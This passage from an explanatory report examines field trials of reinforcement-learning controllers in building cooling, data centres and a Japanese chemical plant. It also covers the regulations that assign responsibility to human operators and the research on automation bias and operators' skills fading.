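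A later trial by DeepMind, Google and the equipment maker Trane is much better evidence. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes tests at a university and at a complex with shops, flats and a clinic, using an algorithm similar to the data-centre one. The AI and Trane's conventional controller ran the cooling on alternate days for three months. The researchers excluded the two hours after each handover and compared only hours with similar weather and cooling demand. The AI used about 9 per cent less energy at one site and 13 per cent less at the other, even though engineers had tuned the conventional controller beforehand.

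The algorithm considers an action $a$ only if

$$\mu(a) + \alpha\,\sigma(a) \le u,$$

where $\mu$ is the predicted value of, for example, a water temperature, $\sigma$ is how much several separately trained networks disagree about it, $u$ is the limit and $\alpha$ sets the degree of caution. With a limit of 8°C and $\alpha$ = 1, a prediction of 7.6 passes if the disagreement is 0.3 and fails if it is 0.6. The model therefore has less freedom in conditions it knows less about.

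The trial also showed why this would be hard to repeat on a power grid. Trane's controller had often repeated the same actions, so a model trained on its records tended to ignore the effect of its own actions. The researchers checked for this by comparing the model's predictions with what cooling experts expected, and chose its inputs more carefully. They also favoured data from days when the AI was in control, because it sometimes tried actions whose results were uncertain. Nobody is likely to let a model experiment like that on a transmission network. The researchers also left out the order in which the chillers start, because it can change only every few weeks and the model would have had to predict that far ahead.

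Even setting the limits took a lot of work. The AI's commands had to satisfy 59 constraints and the resulting conditions another 24, and some combinations left it no permitted action. Facility managers could easily recognise bad situations but had never had to list them all in advance. Control rooms would probably have the same trouble, since much of what experienced operators know isn't in any manual.

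Direct control has spread since then, but the public evidence is thin. Phaidra (2026), a company co-founded by Gao, announced in March that its AI sends set-points directly to liquid-cooling units in live data centres. It claims 75 to 80 per cent less temperature overshoot than well-tuned conventional controllers, and says the cloud company CoreWeave is extending the system across its liquid-cooled fleet. In October, however, Salivio (2026) reported in *Phaidra partners Aligned on AI data centre operations* that another operator would use a different Phaidra product as a "read-only" layer that spots faults and gives guidance.

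*Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (2026) describes reinforcement learning in production-scale data centres as being at an early stage, and cites savings of only 3 to 5.5 per cent at one tropical site. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) likewise finds that the algorithms have advanced faster than the evidence of their deployment.

### A distillation column in Japan

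At the Yokkaichi plant of ENEOS Materials, a synthetic rubber maker, operators used to adjust two valves on a distillation column about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid level steady and use as much waste heat as possible. Conventional controllers hadn't managed this. According to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, which the supplier Yokogawa sponsored, the company deliberately applied reinforcement learning to a job that still needed people and left alone the loops that already worked well.

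Engineers trained the model on a simulator built from plant data. Operators then spent six months reviewing its recommendations and entering the ones they accepted. This stage can show how the real column responds to the model's choices, which shadow mode can't. *LC-Opt* (2025) proposes a similar path for data-centre cooling, but it uses shadow mode instead of this stage and then gives the model supervised control of less critical equipment.

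The ENEOS model took direct control of the column on 17 January 2022 and ran it for 35 days without a manual takeover. Rules limited what it could do, and the plant's existing alarms and interlocks stayed active. After a longer test, Yokogawa (2023) announced in March 2023 that ENEOS had formally adopted the system. Yokogawa reported that the system used 40 per cent less steam to hold the liquid level than manual control did. An ENEOS manager said in 2026 that the model had run for more than four years without causing problems.

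If the model acts as often as the operators did, the 35-day run contained about 3,400 decisions, which supports a failure rate below roughly one in 1,100. Four years of operation supports a rate below about one in 47,000, which is still far from enough for a process where a leak could start a fire. The interlocks have to provide the rest of the protection. ENEOS seems to understand this, as its manager said that "the AI model was never the only safety barrier".

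The same algorithm now controls part of a system closer to public energy supply. Yokogawa (2025) reports that several AI agents directly control acid gas removal at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. Early results showed 10 to 15 per cent lower use of steam and amine (the chemical that absorbs the gases) and about 5 per cent lower power use, but the companies were still evaluating the agents when they announced these figures.

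### Who answers for the decision

North American grid rules require certified operators in the main real-time control positions. NERC defines an operating instruction as a command by operating personnel. A utility that breaks the reliability standards can be fined more than $1 million a day. Researchers who design AI for grid control rooms accept the same division of authority; *Digital Twin + AI* (Choi, Jain and Zhang, 2024) states that the "Final Decision Belongs to Operator, Not AI". The rules allow automatic control, such as the automatic generation control that sends out corrections all day, but they leave the company and its certified staff responsible for the result.

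Safety certification is a stricter barrier. IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic safety systems, advises against using AI to correct faults at all but the lowest of its four safety levels. At the second level, a system that works continuously must have less than one dangerous failure per million hours. Showing this by testing alone would take about 340 years without a failure, so engineers normally rely on analysing the design, which is much harder with a neural network. These limits apply to the safety system itself, so a learned model can still choose set-points beneath it, as at ENEOS.

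Liability gives suppliers a reason to call their products advisory, because if an operator accepts bad advice, the supplier can argue that the operator made the decision. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls someone in that position a "moral crumple zone", because they take the blame for a system they barely control. New EU rules that apply from 9 December 2026 make it easier for people harmed by defective software to claim compensation from its maker. The rules don't cover damage to property used only for business, so a utility's claim for a ruined transformer would usually depend on its contract.

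The EU's AI Act classes AI as high-risk when it is intended as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The main duties, which now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026, include risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. The people overseeing a system must be able to override or stop it, and the Act mentions the danger of relying on it too much. But they don't have to approve every action, so a closed-loop system can comply.

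The category is also narrower than it sounds. The Act's examples of safety components include systems that monitor water pressure. A model that adjusts aeration to save electricity, or forecasts demand for a dispatch optimiser, may fall outside the category even if it acts without human approval. So the duties apply most clearly to safety functions, where engineers have been least willing to use machine learning, and may not cover some existing closed loops.

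### Does advice leave people in control?

Automation bias can defeat the purpose of leaving the decision to a person. In a 1999 experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, students monitored instruments in a simulated flight task. Those without an automated aid responded correctly to 97 per cent of certain events, compared with 59 per cent for those whose aid failed to flag the same events. When the aid gave wrong advice, participants followed it about two-thirds of the time, even though other instruments contradicted it. Students aren't trained operators, but related experiments found similar errors among professional pilots.

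NERC has warned about operators who fall out of the loop. Someone who only watches automation may have lost track of the grid's condition, and be out of practice, when a problem forces them to take over. The best recent field data come from medicine. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to find growths during colonoscopies. When working without the AI, doctors found growths in 28 per cent of examinations before its introduction and 22 per cent afterwards, though other changes at the centres could explain part of the fall. Casner and colleagues (2014) found that airline pilots' hand-flying had held up fairly well, but that they were weaker at navigating and spotting instrument failures without automation. If control rooms are similar, operators may remember how to open a breaker but take longer to work out which one to open.

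There is just as much evidence that people ignore advice. A 2006 review found that doctors overrode between 49 and 96 per cent of drug-safety alerts. Pilots don't always follow instructions from the collision-avoidance system TCAS, even though they are mandatory. Researchers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory examined radar records from the Boston area and found that only about 13 per cent of responses to "climb" instructions were as quick and strong as TCAS is designed for. In roughly a quarter of cases, the aircraft moved the wrong way. Rejecting advice can be healthier, as when Boston's traffic engineers reversed about a third of the signal changes that Google's software had suggested.

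These findings are compatible, because people come to trust a tool that is nearly always right and dismiss one that keeps raising false alarms. Both habits usually save effort, but they can lead people to follow bad advice or ignore a real alarm in the rare cases when the advice matters most.

Acceptance rates don't show which habit has taken hold. Suppose 95 per cent of a tool's recommendations are right. An operator who approves everything accepts 100 per cent of them, including all the bad ones. A careful colleague who rejects four-fifths of the bad recommendations and mistakenly rejects one in 20 good ones accepts

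$$0.95 \times 0.95 + 0.05 \times 0.2 \approx 91\%.$$

The first operator lets through five times as many mistakes, even though the two rates look similar. A utility could tell the two operators apart by planting wrong recommendations in a training simulator, much as airports add fake weapons to X-ray images to test their screeners. Extra reviewers aren't necessarily a substitute for this kind of test. Advice from the FAA's SMART tool goes through two offices before a local manager sees it, and each reviewer may assume that another has checked it.

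"Advisory" describes who has the authority to decide. How much control that person has depends on how much time and practice they have, and whether they can check the advice against separate information.

### The pressure to close more loops

Reviewing AI recommendations takes a lot of staff time. If a model makes a recommendation every five minutes and an operator needs two minutes to check and enter it, the job takes nearly ten hours a day. Google's operators complained about the time this review took, and a company that sees its staff accept almost every recommendation will naturally wonder whether the review is worth paying for.

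Operators also have reason to let AI act without approval because some equipment is getting faster. In a data centre that trains AI, thousands of processors can go from idle to full power within seconds. Phaidra says conventional cooling controllers respond three to five minutes late, while its own system reacts in under ten seconds because it monitors the power supply instead of waiting for the coolant to warm up. Having a person approve each command would lose most of that advantage. Speed is a weaker reason where conventional automation is already fast enough, as it often is on the grid.

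Staff shortages may be the strongest pressure on operators to let AI act. NERC's *Comments of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation*, sent to the US Department of Energy in April 2024, describe competition for skilled workers as an emerging risk. They suggest that AI could let less experienced operators do the work of senior ones and could adjust protection settings that people now change by hand. These ideas were preliminary, and NERC compiled its list of grid applications partly from a 2016 slide deck and AI-generated information.

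The first suggestion is hard to reconcile with NERC's warning about operators falling out of the loop. A junior operator who can do a senior's job only with the tool's help isn't a good fallback when the tool fails. ENEOS may eventually face the same problem. Its division director called the retirement of experienced staff one of the industry's severe challenges, and ENEOS relied on those workers' judgement to keep the column steady before it introduced the AI. Operators can still switch the model off, but after enough years few may have run the column by hand.
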